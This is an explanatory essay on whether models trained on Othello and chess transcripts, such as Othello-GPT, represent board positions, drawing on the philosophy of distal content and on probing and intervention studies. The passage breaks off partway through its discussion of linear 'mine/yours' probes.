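# Do Othello and chess models represent the board? Distal content in models trained on game transcripts

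## Game transcripts, hidden boards and the question of what a model's states are about

A transcript model is a neural network trained only to predict the next move, or the next part of a move, from the earlier moves in the written record of a game. The records are lists such as "C5 C6 D6", with no picture of a board, statement of the rules or commentary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Othello-GPT, which was trained on records of the board game Othello, as the best-known case. Researchers can nevertheless work out from the network's internal activity which disc is on which square, and when they alter that activity, the predicted moves change to fit the altered board. Models trained on chess records have given similar results.

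These results interest philosophers as well as engineers because they bear on what makes an internal state about something outside the system. Othello-GPT's states can be read as being about the board, or as being only about moves and the patterns among them, with "the board" as a convenient human description of those patterns. Games make this dispute unusually easy to define, since the moves and rules together determine the board exactly and a short program can check any claim about it. But because the board follows directly from the moves, it is also hard to distinguish a state that represents the board from one that represents only the input.

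### Content, proximal and distal

The content of a state is what the state is about, and it determines what would make the state correct or incorrect. For example, whether a belief that today is sunny is true depends on the weather, but also on the belief being about sunshine rather than heat (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). Philosophers often treat the possibility of error as essential to representation, because it is hard to see what a state represents if nothing could make it wrong.

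Suppose someone looks across a field at a cow. Light from the cow forms a cow-shaped pattern on the retina, and the pattern causes a state in the brain. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson asks why that state means that there is a cow, when it could just as well mean that there is a cow-shaped pattern on the retina, since both reliably cause it. The cow is the distal candidate for what the state means, because it is further back in the chain of causes, and the retinal pattern is the proximal one.

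The choice between proximal and distal content is also a choice about which situations count as errors. A plywood cut-out in the field could produce the same retinal pattern as a cow. The viewer's state would then be mistaken if it is about cows (distal content), but correct if it is about retinal patterns (proximal content), because the pattern is there.

In a model trained on game transcripts, proximal content is about the input, meaning the moves in the list and the patterns among them. Distal content is about something beyond the input, in this case the position on the board.

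A person who sees a cow receives light from it, but a model trained on text receives only text, so the question of what its states are about is especially pressing. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how those states could connect with a world the model never directly interacts with. They retell a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a superintelligent octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistics of their signals, then cuts the cable and answers in their place. Its replies may pass for human ones, but the octopus has never encountered a coconut, and many people feel that its signals are not about coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière resist that conclusion for some language models. Othello-GPT is in the octopus's situation, except that the "world" behind its signals is small enough to write down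 in full.

### How a transcript model learns

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built Othello-GPT to start with as little information about the game as possible. A language model takes in text as tokens, items from a fixed vocabulary. Othello-GPT's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, numbered row by row. A4 is the 4th token and H6 the 58th, so the record "C5 C6 D6" enters the network as 21, 22, 28. The network uses each number only as a label to look up a separate vector, a list of 512 values that are random before training, so nothing in the input shows that C5 is next to C6 or that the tokens stand for places on a grid.

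The network is an eight-layer transformer, the design behind most large language models. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), it has 25 million parameters, which are the numbers set during training. Each layer computes a new vector for every move in the list, using only the previous layer's vectors for that move and earlier ones. These intermediate values are the model's activations. The network then uses the last layer's vector for the latest move to compute the probability that each of the 60 squares will be the next move.

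Training then compares this forecast with the move that came next. If the model gave that move probability p, its loss is −log p, which is near zero for a confident correct forecast and grows without limit as p shrinks. An algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over millions of games. Where the games consist of random legal moves, no model can predict which legal move will come next, so the best it can do is divide its probability only among the legal moves. Training therefore rewards the model for correctly identifying the legal-move set, the moves that the rules allow next, but never directly for a correct board.

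Researchers have two main tools for studying a model's internal states. A probe is a small, separately trained classifier that reads a chosen property, such as the colour of the disc on one square, from the model's activations. An intervention changes the activations during a run to test how the output changes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, stress that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and that showing the model uses it requires an intervention.

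### Othello and the state map

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an eight-by-eight board. Li and colleagues label rows with letters and columns with numbers, so C4 lies directly below B4. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, White with discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that an unbroken straight line of one or more enemy discs, horizontal, vertical or diagonal, lies between the new disc and another of the player's discs. Every enemy disc trapped this way flips to the player's colour. A player who cannot make such a move passes. The game ends when neither side can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

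A position consists of the disc or piece on each square plus whatever else the rules need, such as whose turn it is. The turn is not always obvious from Othello-GPT's game records, because the vocabulary has no token for a pass and so the colours need not alternate from one move to the next. The extra information matters more in chess, where *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) includes the side to move, the remaining castling rights, the availability of an en passant capture and two move counters. Two chess games can reach the same arrangement of pieces but different positions if a king in one of them has moved and returned to its square, losing the right to castle.

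The state map, written φ, takes a sequence of legal moves to the position that it produces. Its definition runs one move at a time:

φ(no moves) = the starting position

φ(m₁, …, mₜ) = U(φ(m₁, …, mₜ₋₁), mₜ)

Here U is the update rule, which for Othello means placing the disc, flipping the trapped discs and deciding who moves next. Walker and Lyons write this for chess as sₜ = State(m₁:ₜ). *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses a version for Othello that labels each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. The choice between these labels and black and white matters a good deal for probes.

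In the short games C5 C6 D6 and D6 C6 C5, Black makes the first and third moves and White makes the second.

In the first game, Black's disc on C5 traps the white disc on D5 against the black disc on E5, and D5 turns black. White answers on C6. The diagonal from C6 runs through D5 to White's disc on E4, so D5 turns white again. Black then plays D6, which traps D5 against D4, and D5 turns black for the second time. The second game starts with D6 and flips D5 along the same lines in a different order.

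| Game | D5 at the start | After move 1 | After move 2 | After move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 C6 D6 | white | black (between C5 and E5) | white (between C6 and E4) | black (between D6 and D4) |
| D6 C6 C5 | white | black (between D6 and D4) | white (between C6 and E4) | black (between C5 and E5) |

Both games end with Black on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5, White on C6 and E4, and White to move. Two different move sequences that lead to the same position form a transposition. Here the positions differ after the first and second moves and match after the third. Othello has at most about 10²⁸ legal positions but a game tree of roughly 10⁵⁸, so transpositions are very common.

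D5 changed colour three times but appears in neither list. It is one of the four centre squares, which hold discs from the start, so no player places a disc there. D5 therefore cannot appear in any list of moves, and the vocabulary has no token for it. Anything inside the network that varies with the colour of D5 comes from training on moves to the other 60 squares.

A disc's colour also affects which later moves are legal. After C5 C6, Black may play D6 only because D5 is now white. Had White answered C5 with C4, D5 would have stayed black, and D6 would have been illegal because no white disc would have been next to it. A model that predicts legal moves well must therefore respond somehow to the history of flips, though this does not show that it keeps a record of each square.

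*How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a study of how to judge probe scores, offers a good way to isolate what the flips contribute. It compares the real board with the board as it would be if no disc ever flipped. The second board is easy to work out from the list, using only the starting discs, the squares played and the colour of each player. For C5 C6 D6, it matches the real board on every square except D5, which it leaves white. Early in a game, then, a reader of the list can get most of the board right without following the play. Later colours depend on chains of earlier flips, so getting them right requires computing φ.

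φ also depends on which rules are in force. *MetaOthello* (2026) varies them, so that the same move sequence produces different boards under different update rules. The no-flip board is a simple example of the same thing, a second map applied to the same moves. A list of moves does not by itself pick out one board, and Othello-GPT's training data never states which rules apply. The only trace of them is in which moves occur after which.

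### From chess to Othello-GPT

The idea of using a board game in this way came from work on language. When a model writes fluently about a situation, it is hard to tell how accurately it tracks that situation, partly because nobody has a complete description to check against. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, chose chess because it is a simple, constrained and deterministic domain. They trained transformers on sequences of moves, each written as the square a piece leaves followed by the square it reaches, so a researcher can stop the record halfway through a move. After e2e4 e7e5, for instance, a researcher can add "f1" and see where the model predicts the piece on that square will go. The piece is a bishop, which can reach e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the model predicts those squares, it is treating the piece on f1 as a bishop,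 and the researcher has learned this without examining the network's internals.

With enough games to learn from, the models predicted legal moves and located pieces accurately. But this behavioural evidence leaves open what happens inside the models. Li and colleagues started from that question and chose Othello because its rules and positions are much simpler than those of chess, while its game tree is still far too large for a network to memorise. They proposed treating the board as the "world" and looking for a representation of it in the activations.

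They trained one version of Othello-GPT on championship games, using four fifths of a set of about 140,000 from two online archives. They trained another on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves, and held back about 3.8 million more for testing. To score a model, they gave it part of an unfamiliar game and checked whether its most probable next move was legal. The model trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The one trained on championship games, which had well under a hundredth as many games to learn from, did so 5.17% of the time, and an untrained copy of the network 93.29%. The measure is fairly lenient, because it checks only the top choice and ignores how the model ranks the other legal moves, but an error rate of 0.01% still needs explaining.

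Li and colleagues tested the least interesting explanation, that the model had memorised games. Black has four possible opening moves: C5, D6, E3 and F4. They made a new training set of 20 million games in which no game opened with C5, which removes a quarter of the game tree. The model trained on this set still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. It could not have memorised games that began with C5, because its training set contained none.

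Transpositions limit what this test can rule out, as Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The new training set excluded games that open C5 C6 D6 but not games that open D6 C6 C5, and both openings reach the same position. So the model may have seen the continuations of many "new" positions through a different move order. Li and colleagues reply that they wanted to exclude memory of the input, and that the network only receives moves. That is fair as far as it goes, but to use the D6 games when it continues a C5 game, the network has to treat two different move lists as equivalent, and these lists have their resulting position in common.

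### Does it represent the board?

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates what probes and interventions found in Othello-GPT with a creature that calls out next moves for an ongoing Othello game. The moves are nearly always legal, and you then find a grid of two sorts of seeds that shows the exact state of the game. This strongly suggests that the creature is keeping track of the board and basing its calls on it. The comparison is persuasive partly because the seeds look like a board to a human. Nothing in Othello-GPT's activations looks like a board until someone who already knows the rules trains a probe to find one.

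The researchers' own vocabulary does not settle the matter either. *MetaOthello* reports that work in this field has converged on a working definition of a world model as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. But because the moves determine the position, a network that merely kept an exact copy of the move list would hold enough to reconstruct the board by applying φ, and nobody would say that such a copy is about discs on squares. Li and colleagues ask a slightly different question, which is whether a network memorises surface statistics or represents the process behind the sequences. Even if a network computed every flip correctly, with no shortcuts, one could still ask whether the result is about a board or is an elaborate summary of the moves so far.

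Garson describes size constancy in vision: a tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it flies towards you, although its image on the retina keeps changing. When many different inputs lead to the same internal state, it is awkward to say that the state is about any one of them, and some philosophers take this as a reason to assign it distal content. A network that responded alike to the move orders C5 C6 D6 and D6 C6 C5 would be similar in this respect. But the tennis ball is a physical object that reflects light into the eye, whereas a program chose the moves in the 20 million random games, and no player ever put a disc on a board. If the position in those games is something beyond the moves, it is something abstract that the moves and the rules already determine.

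Does the board state count as distal content, or is it just another name for a pattern in the input? What would either answer imply for language models? Their training text was mostly written by people who could observe the world, but it seldom determines the state of that world the way a list of moves determines the state of a board.

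## What a board feature might represent

A board feature is a direction or pattern in a model's activations from which a probe can read the state of a square. For example, a researcher might find a pattern in Othello-GPT's activations that changes with the colour of the disc on D5. The researcher chose to look for the square, but other things change along with it, such as which moves are legal next, so the pattern may not be about the square even though the name suggests it is. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that an internal state may covary with many things at once, and that correlation alone cannot show which of them the state represents.

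### Five candidates

Let h be the moves so far, L(h) the set of legal next moves, and F(h) the set of all legal ways to finish the game from h. Together, the board features might represent any of the following.

| Candidate | Definition | What would make the state wrong |
|---|---|---|
| History class | all move lists h′ with φ(h′) = φ(h) | the moves so far do not belong to the class |
| Legal-move set | L(h) | a legal move is missing, or an illegal one is included |
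| Future class | all move lists h′ with F(h′) = F(h) | the moves so far allow different continuations |
| Abstract position | φ(h) | a square, or the player to move, differs from φ(h) |
| Concrete board | the physical board, or the array in a computer's memory, on which the game took place | that object is in a different arrangement |

The history class, the legal-move set and the future class are proximal contents, because they consist only of moves or lists of moves. A concrete board is clearly distal. It is harder to classify the abstract position, which is what most researchers seem to have in mind. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), for example, describes Othello-GPT as having learned a hidden internal model of the game's rules and board state.

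Another possibility is that a board feature represents the exact list of moves. This is easy to test, because the feature would then have to differ between transpositions such as C5 C6 D6 and D6 C6 C5.

### What an experiment could separate

The definitions run in a fixed order, from finer distinctions to coarser ones:

φ(h) = φ(h′) ⇒ F(h) = F(h′) ⇒ L(h) = L(h′)

If two move lists lead to the same position, the same sequences of moves can legally follow both, so the same moves are legal next. But in Othello, two lists can have the same legal next moves without allowing all the same continuations, and they can allow all the same continuations without leading to the same position.

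Different Othello positions can have the same set of legal moves, even after a single move. If Black opens with C5, White has one disc left, on E4, and can reply on C4, C6 or E6. If Black opens with D6, White has the same disc and the same three replies. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call the grouping of positions by their legal moves the "next-token coarsening", which puts these two openings in the same group. The possible continuations still differ, because D6 can be played later in the first game but not in the second. An experimenter can therefore collect positions with the same legal moves and check whether the board features differ between them.

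Later in the game, different positions can belong to the same future class. Suppose the corner square H8 is the only empty one. Whether anyone can play there depends on the 21 discs in its row, column and diagonal. The other 42 discs can no longer flip or help to trap anything. Changing their colours would change the position, and perhaps the winner, but not the possible continuations of the record, which does not list the winner. Nearly every random game reaches the point where one square is left, since *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that 99.1% of the synthetic games run to full length. A disc can also stop affecting the possible continuations much earlier, as soon as every line through its square is full. If a probe still read the colours of such discs correctly, the activations would hold more information than the future class. That would be fairly weak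 evidence about content, though, because training gives the network no particular reason to erase information that is no longer useful.

No test of this kind can separate the history class from the abstract position when the position is reachable. Reachable positions and history classes correspond one to one, so anything that correlates with one correlates equally well with the other. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, work with groups of past sequences in the same way, and remark that it makes little difference whether one thinks of the group or its label.

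The history class and the position differ only for boards that no legal game can reach. Othello starts with discs on D4 and D5, and players never remove a disc, so no legal game produces a board with D4 empty or one with D5 empty. These two boards are different positions, but they have the same history class, the empty one. The experiments in which Li and colleagues edit Othello-GPT's activations to match unreachable boards are therefore especially interesting. Someone who prefers the history class could reply that each feature could be about its own class, such as "the histories after which D5 is white", and that an unreachable board would then be a combination of classes with no history in common. But this reply sorts the histories by square and colour, so it describes them in terms of the position.

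Another problem is that no experiment on the network can show whether a state is about the concrete board or the abstract position. If a player's sleeve turns over a disc and nobody notices, the board no longer matches φ(h), so a state about the concrete board would be wrong while a state about the abstract position would still be right. But the network receives the same list of moves whether or not the disc is turned over, so its activations are identical.

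The gap between the abstract position and a physical board is easier to see in chess, because a chess position includes more than where the pieces stand. After the moves e4 a6 e5 d5, White's pawn on e5 may capture the pawn on d5 en passant, moving to d6 as if the black pawn had advanced only one square. After e4 d5 e5 a6, the pieces stand on the same squares and it is again White's turn, but the capture is illegal, because the right to make it lasts for only one move. So the arrangement of the pieces does not determine which moves are legal, and it does not show who may still castle. If a chess model has a state that tracks these rights, that state cannot be about the arrangement of the physical pieces, but it could be about the full position. However, a castling right largely consists in the king and a rook not having moved yet, so in chess even the abstract position is partly a summary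 of the moves.

### What prediction requires

Training rewards prediction, so one can also ask which of the candidates a perfect predictor would need. Shalizi and Crutchfield put two pasts in the same group, called a causal state, when they give the same probability to every possible future:

h ~ h′ if P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every future

They prove that the causal state is sufficient, meaning that it predicts the future as well as the whole past does. It is also minimal, meaning that any grouping of pasts that predicts equally well either matches the causal states or divides them into smaller groups. A group containing two pasts with different futures can give only an average of the two forecasts, which is worse than using the right forecast for each. The proofs cover stationary processes, whose statistics stay the same over time. A game with a beginning and an end is not stationary,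 but the argument about averages still applies.

For random legal games, the causal states are the future classes, because the set of legal continuations determines their probabilities. This holds whether the program chooses evenly among the legal moves or among the finished games that are still possible. The position is therefore sufficient for prediction but not minimal, as the 42 irrelevant discs show. In games between people, the probabilities also depend on the players' skill.

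Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether trained networks contain states of this sort. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An ideal observer who sees only the tokens keeps a belief state, a list η of probabilities for the hidden states, and updates it after each token x:

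η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of each move from one hidden state to another while emitting x, and the denominator rescales the result so the probabilities add to one. For a process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted. Shai and colleagues found a linear map from the network's activations to that fractal.

Another of their processes bears more directly on Othello. It emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on whether the first two differ. An ideal observer of this process has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same forecast for the next token. The distances between the network's internal states matched the distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the distances between next-token forecasts poorly (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept distinctions between belief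 states that the next forecast doesn't need. No single layer contained the whole pattern, so the researchers had to combine the activations of all the layers to see it.

Shai and colleagues explain that a distinction with no effect on the next token may affect a later one, so a network that discarded it would eventually make worse predictions. For recurrent networks, which carry forward only their current internal state, this follows from a theorem. A transformer has access to the whole record at every prediction, so it could in principle discard the distinction and recompute it later. Shai and colleagues therefore treat the claim about transformers as a hypothesis that their results support.

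They also suggest that it explains the Othello findings. In tic-tac-toe, Othello and chess, they write, each board state determines the distribution of future moves, so belief states correspond to board states. This correspondence holds in only one direction, because several boards can determine the same distribution. The explanation therefore covers why a network would distinguish the two openings C5 and D6, but not why it would keep track of a disc that can no longer affect future moves. They add that the full set of belief states for a realistic board game would need more dimensions than the network has, so the network would have to compress any such representation.

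*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies a case closer to a board. A walker moves left, right, up or down on a grid and must reach a fixed endpoint at step 20. Its location and the time are enough to predict the rest of the walk. In one version, obstacles block left and right moves at three locations, and the next step has the same probabilities at all three. The transformers' activations still distinguished the three locations just after the first attention step, which combines information from earlier moves. Later stages turned the location into a prediction. Recurrent networks predicted equally well but separated location from other information less cleanly.

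The attention step in the transformers averaged the vectors for all the moves so far. Opposite moves had opposite vectors, so the average gave the walker's displacement divided by the number of moves. This works because the walker's final position doesn't depend on the order of the steps. Order does matter in Othello, where the disc on D5 can flip several times, so no average of the moves will give its colour. The study shows that training on the next step can produce a representation more detailed than a forecast of the next step, at least in networks of one or two layers. How a network could compute φ for Othello is a separate question.

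The paper concludes that the location is "at once a world-state and a sufficient statistic for prediction". The two coincide here, as the position and the history class do, and the coincidence can support either reading. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that several fields independently developed the idea of a minimal summary of the past, and that one tradition in reinforcement learning defines a state by what it predicts, without assuming anything hidden behind the observations. This lends some support to the view that Othello-GPT's states concern only moves, because the theory that best explains why the states exist doesn't need to refer to a board.

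### Which way the causes run

In perception, the distal thing causes the input. The order is different in a game record. A program that makes random games typically works out the legal moves from the current position, chooses one, writes it down and updates the position. With sₜ for the position after t moves and mₜ for the t-th move, this gives

s₀ → m₁ → s₁ → m₂ → s₂ → m₃ → …

where each position also depends on the one before it. After reading m₁ and m₂, the network has to predict m₃, and the position that matters is s₂. But s₂ did not cause the moves that the network has read. Those moves caused s₂. They also caused the network's internal state, so the state matches the position because both have the same causes.

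A state can be about something that did not cause it, so a feature in Othello-GPT might represent the board even if the board had no effect on the model. Suppose someone listens through a wall while a chef dictates a recipe to an assistant. The chef's words cause the soup to contain onions, and they also cause the listener to believe that it does. The listener's belief is about the soup, even though the soup has no effect on the listener. The analogy is limited because the listener has encountered soup before, while Othello-GPT's only contact with a board has been through game transcripts.

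Positions do affect the network during training, however. The position s₂ limits which moves can come next, the program picks m₃ from among them, and the training algorithm uses m₃ to adjust the network's parameters. Over millions of games, the colours of discs on D5 have helped to shape the parameters by allowing some moves and preventing others. The position affects the network through the move, much as the cow affects the brain through light. This gives the distal reading more causal support than the input alone provides, although an opponent can reply that only the moves ever reached the network.

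The case would be closer to perception if the program sometimes flipped a disc at random without recording it. The list of moves would then no longer determine the board, and a surprising later move would be evidence of a hidden flip. An ideal predictor would need a belief state spread over several boards. In ordinary Othello records its belief is always certain, which makes it hard to distinguish the summary of the moves from the state that generates the next move. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* notes the same limitation in its own experiments and proposes further tests on processes with truly hidden states.

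### Did the random games have a board?

The championship games were played by people, who had a board or a screen in front of them. The 20 million random games were generated by a program, and Li and colleagues describe them only as a uniform sample from the ends of the game tree. Such a program normally stores the board as an array of 64 entries, which exists physically as a pattern of charge in a memory chip. The random games therefore had a concrete board in the sense that each move changed the array, and the array determined which moves could follow.

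But the program did not need an array. It could have stored only the list of moves and recalculated the flips each time, and the records would have been identical. If Othello-GPT's features represent the array, then what they represent depends on a programmer's choice that made no difference to the data or the network. That is odd but possible, just as a photograph can be of one identical twin even if a photograph of the other would look the same.

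New games are a bigger difficulty. When a researcher types in a list of moves that nobody has played, there is no array or wooden board for the features to represent correctly or incorrectly, yet the network processes the list like any other. The abstract position does not have this problem, because φ gives a position for every legal list.

An abstract position cannot be distal if "distal" means "further back in the chain of causes", since abstract objects do not cause anything, but it may be if the word means "beyond the input". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, allow the broader meaning. In their definition, an observation function turns a world into data, and a network contains a model of that world if some simple function, such as a linear probe, recovers from its activations the same description that one would get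 by describing the world directly. The world can be purely mathematical, as in their example of modular addition (clock arithmetic), where it consists of pairs of numbers.

To rule out trivial cases, they also require that no equally simple function can recover the description directly from the data. Occupancy fails this condition because whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the move list, as Li and colleagues mention in a footnote to the original Othello paper. A linear probe that finds occupied squares therefore doesn't show anything that the network had to learn. The colour of a disc is generally not a linear function of the moves, so the case for distal content rests mainly on colour.

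One could still deny that the abstract position is anything beyond the moves by defining a position as the class of histories that lead to it, just as mathematicians can define the fraction ½ as the class of all pairs such as (1, 2) and (2, 4). The first and fourth rows of the table would then refer to the same thing. The best response is probably that a position has parts that a bare class of histories lacks. It consists of squares, each with its own state, arranged in certain lines, and the rule for updating the position works on those parts. If the network's states also have parts that correspond to squares, and later processing uses them separately, that would be a reason to describe the states in terms of the position.

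### A grid or a set of numbers?

Parts and their relations may not be enough, however, because two different subjects can have the same structure. In one simple game, two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, never repeating one, and the first player to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. It sounds nothing like tic-tac-toe. But the numbers fit into a square in which every row, column and long diagonal adds up to 15:

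| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

These eight lines are also the only ways to make 15 from three different numbers between 1 and 9. The record 5 1 2 8 6 4 7 therefore describes both a number game that the first player wins with 2, 7 and 6, and a game of tic-tac-toe in which the first player takes the centre and later completes the top row. The same is true of every other record of either game.

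Suppose we train a transcript model on such records, with a token that marks the end of each game, and a probe finds a feature that tracks whether the first player holds 2. The end token matters because every free number is a legal choice. Without it, the model would need to know only which numbers are left, and training would not reward it for tracking which player holds which numbers. Is the feature about a corner of a grid or about a number?

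Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that finding a matching structure shows very little about what a network represents, because such matches are very common. Distances between states in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. A network's states may also match one structure only as a side effect of matching another that explains its behaviour. Williams looks for the match that explains the network's success at the task it was trained to do. Here that test favours neither grids nor sums, because the training algorithm compares predicted tokens with actual ones and makes the same adjustments whichever the tokens came from.

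The model's inner workings might help settle whether its states are about numbers or a grid. Numbers have sizes, which the squares of a grid lack, and squares have neighbours. One network might detect a win by assigning each token a value, adding up three of them and checking the total. Another might arrange the tokens in two dimensions and check for straight lines. It would be natural to describe the first as working with numbers and the second as working with a grid. A third network might store the eight winning triples, or even look up each record in a table. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use a lookup table for tic-tac-toe as their example of perfect prediction without any model of the game. If a network uses only the triples, nothing inside it favours the grid over the numbers, and its states could be about no more than what the two games share: nine items, eight triples and who holds which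 item.

To argue that the states represent a grid, rather than only the shared structure, one has to look outside the network. The training records might have come from people drawing noughts and crosses, or the model's output might control a pen that draws them. Facts like these could give the states a more specific content, but then two networks with identical parameters would represent different things because their training records had different origins. Some philosophers accept this kind of consequence, while others take it as a reason to say that the states represent only the shared structure.

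### Othello's symmetries

Othello can also be described without a grid. Its rules need only 64 names for the squares and 38 ordered lists of those names, one for each row, column and diagonal of at least three squares. The lists determine which squares lie between which others, but not how far apart the squares are or whether the rows meet the columns at right angles, so the game records cannot provide that information either. If a network uses only the order of squares along lines, its states are about a board in a rather thin sense, since a stretched or slanted board would fit them equally well.

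The board's symmetries create a further ambiguity. Reflecting the board across the diagonal from A1 to H8 leaves the starting position unchanged and exchanges the opening moves C5 and E3, as well as D6 and F4. It turns every legal game into another legal game that is equally likely among the random games. The same holds for a reflection across the other long diagonal and for a half-turn, but not for a quarter-turn, which swaps the two players' starting discs. A feature that matches C5 therefore matches E3 equally well, if one reinterprets all the other features in the same way. Studying the network's inner workings could help with numbers and grids, but it cannot help here because a symmetry preserves every relation that the rules use.

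The link between squares and tokens helps determine which square a feature represents. Token 21 enters the network when a record lists C5, and the feature for C5 responds to that token and not to the one for E3. This connection is causal and easy to check, though it depends on the numbering scheme the researchers chose. The four centre squares have no tokens, so their features are linked to them indirectly, through other squares. D5, for example, is where the row of D6 crosses the column of C5.

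No token in the vocabulary stands for black or white. If the four starting discs swapped colours and White moved first, the possible game records would all be the same. So nothing the network receives could make a feature about black discs rather than white ones. The feature could be about the discs of whoever moved first, or of the player whose turn it is, since swapping the colours doesn't change these descriptions. To say that a feature represents black in any stronger sense, one would have to appeal to actual discs on an actual board.

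## Reading the board from a model's activations

A property is decodable from a network's activations if a probe trained on them can accurately predict the property in games left out of its training. Decodability does not show that the network uses the property, meaning that the network's output depends on it. You can tell from a refrigerator's hum whether the compressor is running, but the refrigerator does not use the hum to keep food cold.

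In Othello, the moves determine the position, so a sufficiently powerful probe could recover every square from activations that stored only the move list. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the board, unless we know how much of the computation the probe did.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

Let x be the 512 activations that a given layer computes for the latest move. A linear probe for one square computes

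p = softmax(Wx)

where W is a table of 3 × 512 weights. Each row of W gives a weighted sum of the activations, one for each state the square could be in, and the softmax function turns the three sums into probabilities. A two-layer probe computes

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

Here W₂ produces weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ combines the results. The extra step lets the probe detect conditions such as "one of these two is high, but not both", which no single weighted sum can detect. Training adjusts the probe's weights but not the network's.

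Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty, trained probes on 80% of their data and tested them on the rest. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. These are the error rates at the best layer for each combination:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
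| Two-layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds, and the standard deviations were at most 0.1 percentage points, so the gaps are not noise. They concluded in 2022 that the network represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

They also found that accuracy depended on how long a square had been in its current state. Probes of moderate size were most accurate some time after a square had last changed, and less accurate just after the change or long after it.

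### Mine, yours or empty

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned the claim about nonlinearity after about a year. It used the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of black or white. A linear probe then read up to 99.6% of squares correctly on 1,000 test games. With the old labels, a linear probe reached 75.0% and a two-layer probe 98.7%. Guessing each square's most common state at each point in a game, without looking at the moves, gave 61.8%.

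Some simple algebra explains the jump. Write c = +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, t = +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and m = +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

c = t × m

If the activations contain a direction for m, a linear probe can recover m. To get c, the probe would have to multiply m by t, and a weighted sum cannot multiply two quantities that both vary. A two-layer probe can, which is why Li and colleagues succeeded with one, and the nonlinearity they found came from using c as the label.

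The two codings also change at different times. In the game C5 C6 D6, the disc on D5 starts white and changes colour on every move, but it is "yours" throughout because the player to move also changes each time. As long as nobody passes, each move switches the labels of all the discs already on the board except the ones it flips.

The relabelling matters for content because it changes what would make a feature wrong. Othello-GPT has no token for black or white, so its features could concern the discs of whoever moved first or those of the player whose turn it is. The linear result supports the second reading. On that reading, a feature that marks D5 as "yours" is mistaken if the disc there belongs to the player about to move, whatever its colour. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* calls this perspective egocentric. "The cow is on my left"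 is also egocentric, because it can become false when the speaker turns round and the cow stays put.

A description in terms of "mine" and "yours" can still describe the board, although one might count it in favour of proximal content because these are exactly the categories that decide which moves are legal. "On my left" is also relative to a speaker, and it still locates the cow. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" and "yours" into "black" and "white", or back, without losing information.

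A more serious worry is that the experimenters chose the categories. Both teams wrote down their labels in advance and measured how well they fitted the activations, rather than discovering them there. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They imagine a network that computes gravitational force and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron can be described as representing distance nonlinearly or squared distance linearly, so any claim that a network represents something linearly presupposes a way of describing that thing. The linear description may be more natural for this network, since the force depends on the squared distance.

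Some evidence for the mine/yours code does not depend on probe labels. A transformer's attention heads select which earlier moves to draw information from. Nanda and colleagues found some heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found that about 87% of the heads in the fourth layer of their network attended to the current player's moves, and nearly all the rest to the opponent's. These patterns suggest a mine/yours code, but a head that attends to every other move may only be picking out alternate positions in the list.

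Nanda and colleagues assign "mine" and "yours" by whether the move number is odd or even. This matches the player to move until somebody passes, after which the labels are reversed. That might explain part of the drop in probe accuracy they saw late in games.

After the network's first attention step, their linear probes could also distinguish empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. This is unsurprising, because the move list names every square that a player has filled. More interestingly, a probe could identify the discs that the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score of 0.97. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect.

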